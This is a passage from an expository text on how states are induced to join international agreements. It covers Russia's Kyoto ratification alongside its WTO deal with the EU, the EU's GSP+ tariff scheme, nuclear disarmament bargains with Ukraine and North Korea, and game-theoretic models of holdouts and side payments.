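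The second part is harder to reproduce because the rules of the game prevented those who voted for linkage from cheating. Governments can break treaties, and they do not know one another's payoffs. The students were also equals playing for a few euros, whereas a large economy can do far more damage with a tariff than a small one can in return. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how linkage can collapse, even when everyone would gain from it, than of how often governments would succeed at it.

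## Trade concessions for joining

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment used trade to punish outsiders, but governments can also reward states for joining by offering trade benefits. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified that autumn, which brought the climate treaty into force. The EU also offers lower tariffs to developing countries that ratify a list of conventions.

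### Why Kyoto needed Russia

Under the terms quoted in United Nations treaty records, the Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrial states that together produced at least 55% of all industrial states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%, according to the Sun Journal.

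| Industrial states that ratify | Share of 1990 emissions | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| All except Russia | 83% | Yes |
| All except the United States | 64% | Yes |
| All except both | 47% | No |

At first, no single state could block the treaty. But after President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining industrial states had only 9 percentage points to spare. By mid-2004 more than 120 states had ratified, but the industrial states among them covered only 44% of the 1990 emissions. Australia, which had also refused to ratify, would have added just 2 points, so only Russia could bring the treaty into force.

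The choice of 1990 as the base year gave Russia much of this power, because it counted the emissions of Soviet-era factories that had since closed. It also made it very easy for Russia to meet its target, which was to keep its emissions in 2008–2012 at or below their 1990 level. By 2000 Russia's emissions had fallen by about 30%, so they could grow by more than 40% before it had to cut anything.

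### The deal of May 2004

Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, announced at a summit in September 2002 that Russia would ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but the government then sent mixed signals for two years. At a climate conference in 2003, Putin said that noble ideas should guide the decision more than quick economic benefit, but also joked that Russians would spend less on fur coats in a warmer world. In *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, Henry and Sundstrom (2007) argue that Putin wanted to keep other governments uncertain so that they would offer something in return for ratification.

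Russia was also trying to join the WTO, which required it to agree terms with each member that wanted to negotiate. The EU's terms mattered a great deal because it accounted for more than half of Russia's trade. In October 2003 it set six conditions, all on opening Russia's energy market, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. The EU's main complaint was that cheap gas gave Russian exporters of metals and chemicals an unfair advantage. The following April, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that Putin offer higher gas prices and ratification of Kyoto in exchange for the EU's agreement to Russia's WTO entry.

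Russia and the EU signed a trade deal on May 21, 2004. Russia promised to raise the price of gas for its own industry from about $30 per thousand cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by the end of 2010. The EU had originally wanted domestic prices to match export prices, which were over $100, and The Economist (2004) called the result a big win for Russia. The promised increase was in line with Russia's existing energy strategy, according to *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO (en)* (2004).

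The EU got some of what it wanted, including caps of 7.6% on Russia's average tariff for industrial goods and 13% on its average tariff for farm products. But Pascal Lamy, its trade commissioner, admitted that European banks and insurers still could not open branches freely in Russia, according to Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004).

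Putin said the same day that the trade deal and the climate treaty were not linked, but added that the EU's flexibility on the WTO "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol" (Lawrence Journal-World, *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*). He gave no timetable for ratification, so the EU had signed the trade deal in return for a spoken promise. But Russia still needed European goodwill to complete its WTO entry, which gave Putin a reason to keep his word.

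Both houses of Russia's parliament approved the protocol in October, and Putin signed it in early November, according to China Daily (2004). Later that month Russia's ambassador gave the ratification papers to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, in Nairobi. The protocol entered into force 90 days later, on February 16, 2005.

Russia waited much longer for its reward. Lamy had expected it to join the WTO in 2006 at the earliest, but it became a member only in August 2012. The EU could promise its own support but not that of other members. Russia did not reach terms with the United States until late 2006. Georgia, already a member, held up the talks after its 2008 war with Russia. Russia also delayed the talks in 2009 by announcing that it would apply jointly with Belarus and Kazakhstan, a plan it later dropped.

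### Why Putin ratified

The strongest evidence for a trade bargain comes from Alexander Golub, an economist at the American campaign group Environmental Defense. He told Henry and Sundstrom that the group had acted as a go-between and suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world-level gas prices. The EU then relaxed that demand. The day before the deal, Russia's envoy to the EU said that ratification would depend on the EU satisfying Russian interests in other areas, such as the WTO.

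Golub's group had campaigned for ratification, so it had some reason to exaggerate its role. The EU also had commercial reasons to settle, since the deal lowered Russian tariffs on European goods, and it might have accepted similar terms without Kyoto. Still, a public statement by Russia's envoy is hard to dismiss, and Russia ratified within six months of the deal after years of delay.

Money from the treaty itself is a weaker explanation. Kyoto let countries sell emission permits they did not need, and Russia had more to spare than anyone else. In 2001, estimates of its possible income ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. But *Russia and Japan* (2006) notes that the United States would have been the most important buyer. By 2004, after the American withdrawal, one consultancy's estimate was only $150 million to $2 billion. If permit income had been Putin's main motive, Russia would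 have had much less reason to ratify in 2004 than before the United States withdrew.

However, a coalition of large companies responsible for more than a third of Russia's greenhouse gas emissions lobbied for the treaty, hoping that foreign investors would pay to modernize Russian plants in return for emission credits. This lobbying helps explain why Russian industry did not unite against ratification the way energy companies had in the United States.

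Putin may also have wanted to improve Russia's image. European leaders, including the French president, Jacques Chirac, had repeatedly pressed him to ratify. German Gref, the economy minister who had negotiated the WTO deal, said shortly before ratification that the Kremlin saw it mainly as a symbolic gesture to improve Russia's standing abroad. Henry and Sundstrom reply that a government motivated mainly by image would have ratified much earlier. Gref was also unlikely to admit publicly that Russia had ratified in exchange for concessions.

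All these explanations depend on Putin's control over the decision. His chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the treaty, claiming that Russia's economy would double in a decade and push emissions above the limit. Most economists disagreed because Russia was using less carbon per unit of output. Economists at Environmental Defense estimated that emissions would reach only 86% of the limit even if the economy doubled. But officials assumed that Illarionov spoke for the president, so they fell silent or turned against ratification. When Putin announced his decision, the ministries supported it almost unanimously.

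This control made Putin a good partner for a trade bargain. He could hold out without losing votes at home, and once he agreed, parliament was almost certain to follow. Offering a concession to an American president would have been much riskier, since the Senate could still refuse. But Putin's power explains only how he was able to bargain, not what he wanted.

Henry and Sundstrom conclude that trade and image mattered most. The trade deal probably explains why Russia ratified in 2004. But Russia might have ratified eventually without it, because ratification cost almost nothing and promised at least some income and goodwill.

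### What the EU got for its concession

Russia's ratification gave legal force to the other industrial states' targets and allowed an international market in emission permits to begin. It did not require Russia to reduce its own emissions. Henry and Sundstrom quote two Russian researchers who predicted that Russia could choose "compliance without implementation", and it largely did. Russia was the last industrial state to submit a full emissions inventory, in 2007, and its emissions were still about 30% below the 1990 level in 2012.

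The EU may have given up a larger environmental gain in the trade talks. According to the summary of the deal, higher gas prices would encourage Russian industry to use energy more efficiently and so support Kyoto's goals. If so, the prices of over $100 that the EU first demanded would have done more for those goals than the $49–57 it accepted. But some factories might have switched from gas to coal, and Russia might never have agreed to the higher price.

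Russia's surplus permits could also have weakened the treaty. Suppose a country needs to cut its emissions by 10 million tonnes but instead buys 10 million tonnes of permits that Russia has to spare because its factories closed in the 1990s. Both countries would comply without cutting any emissions. Kyoto could not take effect without Russia, so the EU had to accept this risk if it wanted a binding treaty.

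The first round of targets ended in 2012. Governments agreed that December on a second round to run until 2020, but Russia, Japan and New Zealand refused to take on new targets. Canada had already withdrawn from the protocol. Russia also objected to new limits on using leftover permits.

By then the EU had little left to offer through the WTO. Russia had become a full member four months earlier, and other members could not expel it for refusing a climate target. But Russia had made its refusal clear well before it joined, so membership does not explain the refusal. The 2004 exchange did not cover a second round of targets. Neither side had formally acknowledged an exchange, so the EU had no written promise to enforce.

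The EU's bargain was therefore a reasonable way to bring the treaty into force but a poor way to change Russian climate policy. Ten years later, Ifri's *Russia and Global Climate Politics* (2014) found that Russia had still not taken serious political measures at home against climate change.

### Lower tariffs for ratifying conventions

Since 2005 the EU has run a scheme called GSP+, which removes tariffs on about two-thirds of product categories for developing countries that ratify a list of conventions. The current list has 27 conventions on human rights, labor, the environment, drugs and corruption, including the Kyoto Protocol. A country must also have a low enough income, depend on a narrow range of exports, and commit to implementing the conventions.

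Unlike the offer to Russia, GSP+ has public terms that are the same for every applicant. A country can't get lower tariffs by holding out, and the EU can take the benefit away if the country breaks its commitments. As of July 2026, the scheme had eight members: Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan. The EU imported about €11.5 billion of goods under it in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Generalised Scheme of Preferences covering the period 2023-2025* (2026), and more than half came from Pakistan.

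The scheme's value as an inducement is smaller than these figures, because most of these countries could get some tariff reductions without ratifying anything. For example, GSP+ saves €12.0 million in duties on Cabo Verde's exports, but the EU's standard scheme would save €3.9 million. The reward for meeting the extra conditions is therefore €8.1 million, and European importers receive part of it.

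The least developed countries have no immediate trade reason to ratify, since they can already export everything except arms to the EU without tariffs. Bangladesh has nevertheless ratified all 27 conventions, perhaps because it valued them for other reasons or was preparing to lose its status as a least developed country. If all these countries moved to the standard scheme, their annual tariff savings would fall from about €3.3 billion to €0.75 billion. GSP+ would preserve most of the savings on paper, but its stricter rules on where goods are made would reduce the benefit for clothing exporters.

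El Salvador ratified the International Labour Organization's main conventions on trade unions to qualify for GSP+. For years its governments had declined to join them, arguing that they conflicted with a constitution that did not let public employees form unions. The EU admitted El Salvador to the scheme on the condition that it ratify the conventions by the end of 2006, and it did so that September. The next year its Supreme Court ruled part of one convention unconstitutional. The EU opened an investigation in 2008, and in 2009 El Salvador amended its constitution and kept its preferences. The scheme therefore secured a ratification and a change in the law, although employers may not respect the new constitutional right.

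Sri Lanka lost its preferences in August 2010, after an EU investigation found that it had failed to carry out three human rights treaties, including the Convention against Torture, during the last years of its civil war. The EU offered to delay the withdrawal if Sri Lanka committed to a list of reforms, but the government refused, calling the demands interference in its internal affairs. A new government took office in 2015 and promised reforms. The EU restored the preferences in 2017, although a counterterrorism law it wanted Sri Lanka to replace was still in force.

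Sri Lanka never left the three treaties. The loss of trade benefits did not lead the government responsible for the violations to change its policy, but the prospect of regaining them may have encouraged its successor to do so. The change of government had many other causes, so it is hard to tell how much the tariffs contributed.

### Has GSP+ improved compliance?

All eight members remained parties to all 27 conventions from 2023 to 2025, and none added new reservations, which are statements that exclude or modify part of a treaty for the state making them. Pakistan reduced the number of crimes punishable by death, and Uzbekistan continued its efforts to end forced labor. But the European Commission found reports of torture, weak courts and restrictions on the press in many members. Child labor persisted, and labor inspectors often lacked the capacity to enforce the law.

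The Commission is reviewing its own program, and its report does not compare members with similar countries outside the program. Some of the reforms might have happened anyway, particularly since governments that already plan to reform have more reason to apply. The report is therefore good evidence that tariff preferences can keep states formally in a treaty, but much weaker evidence that they change how those states behave.

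The EU can withdraw the preferences, but the process is slow. The European Union's *Applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026) sets out the procedure from January 2027. The Commission will review each member in three-year cycles, with at least one visit per cycle. If it has reasonable doubts about a country's compliance, it opens a case, and the country must prove that it is complying. The country has up to three months to respond, the Commission has three more to decide, and any withdrawal takes effect six months after that. A government therefore has up to a year to make changes before it loses anything.

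The withdrawal can cover all of a country's exports or only certain products. The Commission must first study the likely social and economic effects, since garment workers who had no part in the violations may lose their jobs. This requirement makes the threat more humane, but it may also make governments doubt that the EU will carry it out.

Under the new rules, existing members must also do more to keep their preferences. The European Commission's *Generalised Scheme of Preferences* explains that the list will grow to 32 conventions and that the Paris Agreement on climate change will replace Kyoto. Existing members must reapply by the end of 2028 with a plan for carrying out all 32. The EU may also withdraw preferences from countries that do not cooperate in taking back their own citizens who are in Europe illegally. Member countries have no vote on these changes, much as NPT members outside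 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no vote on its export rules.

A country can also lose the tariff benefit by becoming richer. If the World Bank classifies it as an upper-middle-income country for three years in a row, it leaves the scheme. By 2025, Mongolia had held that classification for two years. A country that leaves remains bound by the conventions it ratified but no longer receives the trade benefit that was supposed to encourage compliance.

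### Do states receive rewards for ratifying?

Legal scholars have often suggested that governments ratify human rights treaties because they expect other states to reward them. Nielsen and Simmons (2015), in *Rewards for Ratification*, tested whether states that ratify receive such rewards. They studied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention against Torture, and an optional part of each that lets individuals bring complaints against a state.

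For each ratification, they looked at the five years before it and the six years starting with the year of ratification. They compared this period with a similar one in a country that had not ratified, matched on characteristics such as income and past aid. They also controlled for each country's human rights record, to avoid mistaking a reward for better behavior for a reward for signing.

The estimates show no clear increase in aid. For the four commitments, they ranged from a loss of $0.66 per person over six years to a gain of $1.25, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Of 448 alternative versions of the analysis, only 16 suggested any reward. However, the data do not rule out a gain of up to $2.74 per person from joining the civil rights covenant, which would be large compared with average aid of $7.40.

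The results for trade were slightly more encouraging. Countries that joined the covenant or accepted complaints under the torture convention were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to sign a trade agreement with a given partner that had already made the same commitment. The other two commitments had no clear effect, and actual trade did not increase after any of them. Ratification did not make investment treaties more likely either.

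Praise was also rare. Nielsen and Simmons searched 34,335 EU press releases from 1985 to 2010 and found only 16 that praised a country for joining or carrying out a human rights treaty, compared with 31 that criticized countries for violating one. Ratifying may therefore mainly give a government's critics a commitment to cite against it. The US State Department's daily briefings contained no praise for ratification. Ratifying countries did not receive more visits from European or American officials, and Amnesty International criticized them as often as before.

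Donors have good reason not to reward a treaty signature alone, because they can and often do look directly at how a government treats its people. When the US Congress restricted aid to serious human rights violators in 1975, it commissioned reports on each country's conduct instead of relying on its treaty memberships. Norwegian officials, whose government is among the most generous donors, told Nielsen and Simmons that treaty membership played no part in their aid decisions.

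These findings do not rule out occasional bargains. The study measures average effects across thousands of pairs of countries, so a few targeted deals could easily go undetected. It also counts trade agreements between countries and does not separately test one-sided offers such as GSP+. El Salvador knew which tariff benefits it would lose if it did not ratify, while most governments that join a human rights treaty have no such offer.

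## Security assurances and payment for disarmament

Tariff preferences can offset the cost of a labor law, but they do little for a state that thinks it needs a weapon to survive. In August 1976 the United States offered Pakistan 100 fighter aircraft if it gave up its plan to buy a reprocessing plant, which could have supplied plutonium for a bomb. Pakistan refused (Cleary 2012, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*). It had lost a war to India in 1971, and India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had said years earlier that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves, even go hungry" to get one too.

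Pakistan had asked for an American security guarantee after India's test, but President Ford's administration would not give one. The aircraft were a poor substitute. The United States had cut off arms to Pakistan during the 1965 war with India, so Pakistan had reason to doubt that American support would last through another war.

### Offers to a frightened state

*Security Assurances* (Knopf, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of assurance that states that gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT have asked for. A negative assurance is a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against them, and a positive assurance is a pledge to help them if another state uses nuclear weapons against them. A state gives up little by offering a negative assurance, but the pledge has little value if that state is the one the recipient fears.

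An alliance offers more, because the protector promises to fight. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combine a statistical analysis with a study of South Korea and find that such guarantees significantly reduce allies' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. But this works only while allies believe the promise. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes an unprecedented crisis of confidence among Poland, Germany and the Nordic countries, and Dalton (2026) reports that some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw now see merit in allies having their own nuclear weapons.

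Sanctions relief and diplomatic recognition can also persuade a state to disarm, if it believes that the punishment will stop. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, describes an assurance dilemma, in which the more a government does to make its threats believable, the harder it is to believe that it will hold back once the other side gives in. South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear program in the 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

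### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. It also had 176 long-range missiles and 44 bombers to carry them. Pifer (2011), one of the American negotiators, describes in *The Trilateral Process* how Ukraine came to give them up.

Ukraine had said since 1990 that it intended to be free of nuclear weapons, but it wanted security promises, compensation for the uranium in the warheads and help paying to destroy the missiles. Its bargaining position was weaker than the size of its arsenal suggests. Ukrainian troops guarded the weapons, but American officials understood that a launch needed orders from both the Russian and Ukrainian presidents. Many of the missiles and warheads were near the end of their service lives, and Ukraine could not afford to maintain a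 nuclear force. Keeping the weapons would also have cut Ukraine off from the West, and American officials let it know this.

In January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a deal under which Ukraine would send every warhead to Russia, and Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium with fuel for its nuclear power stations. The United States promised at least $175 million to help destroy missiles, silos and bombers. The money came from the Nunn-Lugar program, which Congress had created in 1991 to help dismantle the Soviet arsenal.

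Russia also agreed to write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt as payment for smaller, tactical warheads that it had removed in 1992. This cost Russia little, because Ukraine owed $1.5 billion to $2 billion for gas and American officials had pointed out that Russia was unlikely to collect it.

Ukraine and Russia made the exchange in stages, so neither had to trust the other with much at once. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tons of uranium. Russia's atomic energy ministry had no money to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million and would deduct that from later payments for Russian uranium. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, and by April the fuel was arriving. Ukrainian experts could monitor the dismantling, which assured Ukraine that Russia would not reuse the warheads. A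 dispute over the debt nearly stopped the final shipments in May 1996, but the last trains left one day before the deadline.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine also wanted a treaty that guaranteed its security. American officials refused, because a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval, and offered political "assurances" instead. Ukrainian and Russian each have one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so the Americans stated in the negotiating record that only the weaker meaning applied.

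Ukraine joined the NPT in Budapest on December 5, 1994, and the United States, Russia and Britain signed a six-paragraph memorandum with it. The three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and "existing borders", not to threaten or use force against it, and not to use economic pressure to override its sovereign rights. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them alongside a nuclear-armed state. If Ukraine suffered aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council. All four would consult if anyone questioned whether these commitments were being kept.

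Most of this repeated what the three had already promised elsewhere, and none of them promised to defend Ukraine. Russia broke the first two promises when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The Security Council could do little because Russia can veto its decisions. According to *The Budapest Memorandum* (Cruise, 2026), Ukraine called for consultations in 2014, but Russia refused to attend. The United States and Britain later sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, though the memorandum did not require them to.

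The assurances failed because Ukraine was relying on the restraint of Russia, the state it had most reason to fear, and nobody else had promised to act if that restraint ended. That doesn't mean Ukraine should have kept the warheads. Pifer told Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, that most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia and that replacing it would have cost a huge amount. Pifer has a stake in defending the deal, but this point is hard to dispute. The stronger criticism is that Ukraine permanently gave up its warheads in return for very weakly worded assurances. It may have had no better offer, since neither President Bush nor President Clinton was willing to take a stronger commitment to the Senate.

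In November 2026 the US government said it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine and put it to Congress. Such a guarantee would be close to the treaty Ukraine proposed in 1993. Ukraine had still not seen a written commitment, according to *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026).

### North Korea's freeze

Six weeks before the Budapest signing, North Korea made a deal with the United States that let it keep its nuclear facilities until the United States had delivered almost everything it promised. The *Agreed Framework* (1994) required North Korea to freeze its nuclear reactors and reprocessing plant within a month, under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern power reactors by about 2003 and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. It would also give a formal assurance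 that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | Freezes its plants | Begin oil deliveries and ease trade restrictions |
| Much of the reactor project complete | Accepts full inspections, including of its past activity | Deliver the key nuclear parts |
| Reactors complete | Finishes dismantling its old plants | Hand over the reactors |

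The United States, South Korea and Japan set up an organization called KEDO to carry out their side. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' estimated $4 billion cost, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by Congress's auditors. The United States took on much of the oil bill. Jones (1999), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, testified that shipments were irregular for the first three years because KEDO was short of money. KEDO was at one point $47 million in debt, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*. By July 1999 North Korea had received 1.9 million of the roughly 2 million tons of oil promised by then, at a cost of $222 million, but it could not count on the deliveries and began storing large amounts.

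The reactors were a bigger problem, running about seven years late according to NEI Magazine's *Another KEDO delay*. KEDO could not ship the key parts until the IAEA had verified North Korea's past activity. Verification would take three to five years even with full cooperation, and North Korea would not let the agency begin.

In November 2002, after reports that North Korea had a secret program to enrich uranium, KEDO decided to stop the oil shipments. Within two months North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT. It then restarted its frozen plants. KEDO ended the reactor project in May 2006, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

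The United States and its partners had delivered their promised aid late, and North Korea had apparently been working on another way to build a bomb. Prompt delivery would have removed one of North Korea's grievances, but a government that wanted both the reactors and the bomb would probably have cheated anyway. Still, the deal kept North Korea's known plutonium plants idle for eight years.

### Rewards and threats over nuclear fuel

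The United States has also pressed countries not to make their own nuclear fuel. Cleary's cases include both offers and threats.

| Country | What the United States did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Rewards* | | |
| Iran, 1975–76 | Offered to accept a multinational reprocessing plant, then to buy back used fuel | Refused both |
| Pakistan, 1976 | Offered 100 fighter aircraft | Refused |
| United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Offered nuclear cooperation | Gave up enrichment and reprocessing at home |
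| *Threats* | | |
| South Korea, 1975 | Threatened to withdraw troops and nuclear assistance | Gave up a French reprocessing plant |
| Pakistan, 1977–79 | Cut off aid | Went on to enrich uranium |

The only reward that worked went to a state with no known weapons program, so it gave up little. South Korea gave in to a threat, which was powerful because the United States already protected the country. Pakistan had no such protection to lose. American pressure helped persuade France to cancel a reprocessing plant for Pakistan in 1978, but Pakistan was already turning to enrichment.

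American threats were also weaker when Washington wanted something else from the country it was threatening. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter needed Pakistan's help and offered it $400 million a year. Pakistan rejected the offer as too small, and the next administration agreed to a new package. Five cases are too few to show whether rewards or threats work better in general. Bell et al. (2023) list several more American successes with allies, including West Germany, Sweden and Taiwan, but do not separate coercion from persuasion.

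The terms the Emirates accepted have not become the rule. According to de Guzman's *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (2026), the United States reached a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 that could open the way to enrichment there. AGSI, in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), expected the agreement to take effect in December.

### Disarming now for a promise that runs for decades

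A state that disarms loses bargaining power and gives up something expensive to rebuild. The other side's promise may have to last for decades, through many changes of government. Libya agreed to abandon its nuclear program in 2003, after Britain and the United States worked hard to convince Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him if he did. In 2011, their air forces helped to overthrow him. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and the United States withdrew from that deal in 2018.

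Even a modest doubt about the promise can ruin a good offer. Suppose a state's weapons are worth 100 to it, and the other side offers 10 a year forever. At 5% interest, a certain payment of 10 a year is worth 200 today, so the state should accept. But if there is a 10% chance each year that the payments will stop for good, they are worth only

10 × 0.9 / (1.05 − 0.9) = 60

and the state should refuse, even if the current government is perfectly sincere. To make up for the doubt, the payer would have to offer almost 17 a year.

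Trading weapons for payment in stages reduces the disarming state's risk. If the state hands over a tenth of its weapons at a time and waits for payment each time, it can lose at most that tenth if the payer stops. This worked for Ukraine because warheads and reactor fuel can both be delivered in small units. It worked badly for North Korea because a half-built reactor produces no electricity, so the largest payment could arrive only at the end.

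Payment in advance can get an exchange started, but it shifts the risk to the payer. The $60 million advance to Russia was fairly safe because the United States could deduct it from later bills. The United States and its partners delivered the oil to North Korea one shipment at a time, so they could stop when the deal broke down, but by then they had also spent money on reactors that were never finished.

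Another remedy is for a third party to hold whatever the two sides don't trust each other with. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own every plant able to make material for bombs, but said it would give up its own weapons only once it was sure of its safety. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, refused. In the 1970s American officials suggested a multinational plant for Iran, though Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, privately called the idea a "fraud", since the host could throw out its foreign partners. Something similar happened in North Korea, where used reactor fuel containing plutonium was to stay under IAEA monitoring until a later stage of the deal. The fuel was still there when North Korea expelled the inspectors.

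Protection is the hardest incentive to deliver in stages, because a state needs it most after giving up its last weapon. Stationing troops on an ally's territory comes closest to providing protection in advance, but the protector can withdraw them. In 1970 the United States told South Korea that it would cut its force there from 63,000 to 42,000, and that decision helped lead South Korea to start its nuclear weapons program.

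## Holding out for a better offer

A state that has not yet joined an agreement still has its bargaining power, unlike one that has already disarmed. It may become a holdout, delaying joining to get a better offer. Russia got better offers because its vote on Kyoto was decisive, China and India because they refused to join the ozone treaty before 1990, and Indonesia because it withheld flu viruses.

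### When waiting pays

Suppose a state would join an agreement for a payment of 5, and its entry is worth 30 to the members. The members would like to pay 5, but they would still gain 10 if they paid 20. The state can therefore refuse the first offer and ask for 20. This works only if the members cannot replace it with a similar state, since they could then ignore the demand.

Holding out also makes sense only if the state loses little by waiting. Suppose the members offer 10 now, and the state thinks it might get 30 by waiting a year. If the offer of 10 stays open and the interest rate is 5%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of getting 30 is above 2.5%. If the state would otherwise get nothing, the chance must be above 35%. A state therefore loses very little by waiting when a treaty promises latecomers the same terms as early members.

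Now suppose the agreement needs two such states and is worth 30 to the members only if both join. Each would join for 5, so the deal could cost as little as 10. But each knows the agreement fails without it, so each asks for 20. The members won't pay 40 for something worth 30, and everyone loses a deal that would have left 20 to share. Neither state wants to lower its demand first, because the other could then raise its own.

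### Exaggerated costs

Members rarely know that a state would join for 5. Kerr's *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (1995) studies how a group of rich countries should pay a poorer one whose costs they can't observe. Rich countries' costs were easier to judge in the ozone talks. When the United States banned CFC aerosols in 1978, other governments learned something about what it cost to give up one use of CFCs. Kerr argues that many developing countries collect less information and have less open political systems, which makes it easier for them to exaggerate their costs.

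A state that says it needs 20 may be telling the truth, or it may need only 5. If the members pay 20, they are sure to gain 10. If they offer 5 and refuse to go higher, they gain 25 if the state is bluffing and nothing if it isn't. The low offer is better only if the chance of a bluff is above 40%. Members will therefore often pay 20, and a state that needs only 5 will keep the extra 15. In Kerr's model, too, low-cost countries keep a surplus, while those with the highest costs receive only what they need.

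Kerr's remedy is to sign the contract before the state learns its own costs. Suppose its costs are equally likely to be 5 or 20. The members promise to pay 20 later but charge an entry fee of 7.5 now. The state breaks even on average, and the members pay a net 12.5 instead of 20. If its costs are 20, the state will regret the fee, but the later payment will still cover them, so it has no reason to leave. In practice, few poor governments would pay before receiving anything, and most already know something about their costs.

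A state can also support its claim by refusing to sign. If it really needs 20, it loses nothing by turning down 10, while a bluffing state gives up a gain of 5. Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, finds that when two countries have private information, side payments help to fit a deal to local conditions but also create conflict and therefore delay. In the example, it might take a very long delay to expose a bluff, because at 5% interest a bluffing state would rather wait 22 years for 20 than accept 10 today. Few governments are that patient, but even a few years' delay is harmful if the problem is urgent. Harstad concludes that it is sometimes better to forbid side payments, although a ban could exclude states that really need the money.

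Governments can also send negotiators who dislike the deal. In another of Harstad's models, the negotiators share the gains equally, so one who places a low value on the project brings home a larger payment. Every country then has a reason to send a reluctant negotiator, and the talks fail more often.

Suppose a project is worth 10 to the average country, but an unpredictable change in costs could raise or lower its value to every country by up to 20. Negotiators who share their countries' views and can use side payments agree 75% of the time. If every country chooses its negotiator strategically, that figure is divided by the number of countries.

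| | 2 countries | 10 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Payments allowed, negotiators share their countries' views | 75% | 75% |
| Payments allowed, negotiators chosen strategically | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| No payments, most reluctant country values the project at −10 | 25% | 25% |

Without payments, a country gains nothing by sending a reluctant negotiator, and the outcome depends on the country that likes the project least. Allowing payments therefore helps two countries agree but makes agreement among ten much less likely. The model probably overstates the danger, because it assumes that every country must agree and that countries choose negotiators purely for bargaining advantage.

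### Making things worse before the talks

A state can also raise the payment it can demand by changing its own situation before it negotiates. Beccherle and Tirole (2010) wrote *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* after the 2009 Copenhagen summit left binding commitments to later talks. In their model, two regions first choose their own policies and then negotiate over pollution and payments.

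Suppose one region's pollution costs its neighbor 20, and stopping would cost the region 5. If they split the gain of 15 equally, the neighbor pays 12.5. Now suppose the region builds more coal plants before the talks, which raises the harm to 30 and the cost of stopping to 9. The gain from a deal is now 21, and the neighbor pays 19.5. After the cost of stopping, the region keeps 10.5 instead of 7.5, so it profits from building the plants if they lose less than 3 as an investment. Its neighbor is 7 worse off.

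Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect. It is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power whose pollution badly hurts others, and it is likely to vanish for a small region. But a region with little bargaining power has a different reason to neglect clean technology. It expects a deal to leave it only slightly better off than failed talks would, so it prepares for failure, in which case it would pollute more anyway.

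In this model, postponing the talks always leads to more pollution after the agreement than negotiating at the start would. In some versions, pollution is even higher than if the regions had never negotiated. Beccherle and Tirole therefore recommend that governments that can't yet agree on an ambitious treaty at least limit the permits they issue now for future emissions. A government that has sold many of these permits is likely to allow more pollution if the talks fail.

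### Long and short treaties

Similar problems arise each time a treaty comes up for renewal. Harstad (2024) explains in *On International Cooperation* that a country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to make most of the cuts, while a country that has built none can demand a more generous limit. Countries therefore invest less as the talks approach. If treaties are short, the next talks are always near, and members can end up worse off than with no treaty.

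A long treaty postpones this problem, but it fixes limits decades before anyone knows how much damage the pollution will do or what new technology will cost. Harstad suggests setting strict limits that stay in force unless members agree to relax them. A country that has not invested would then badly need new terms and be in a weak position to ask for them.

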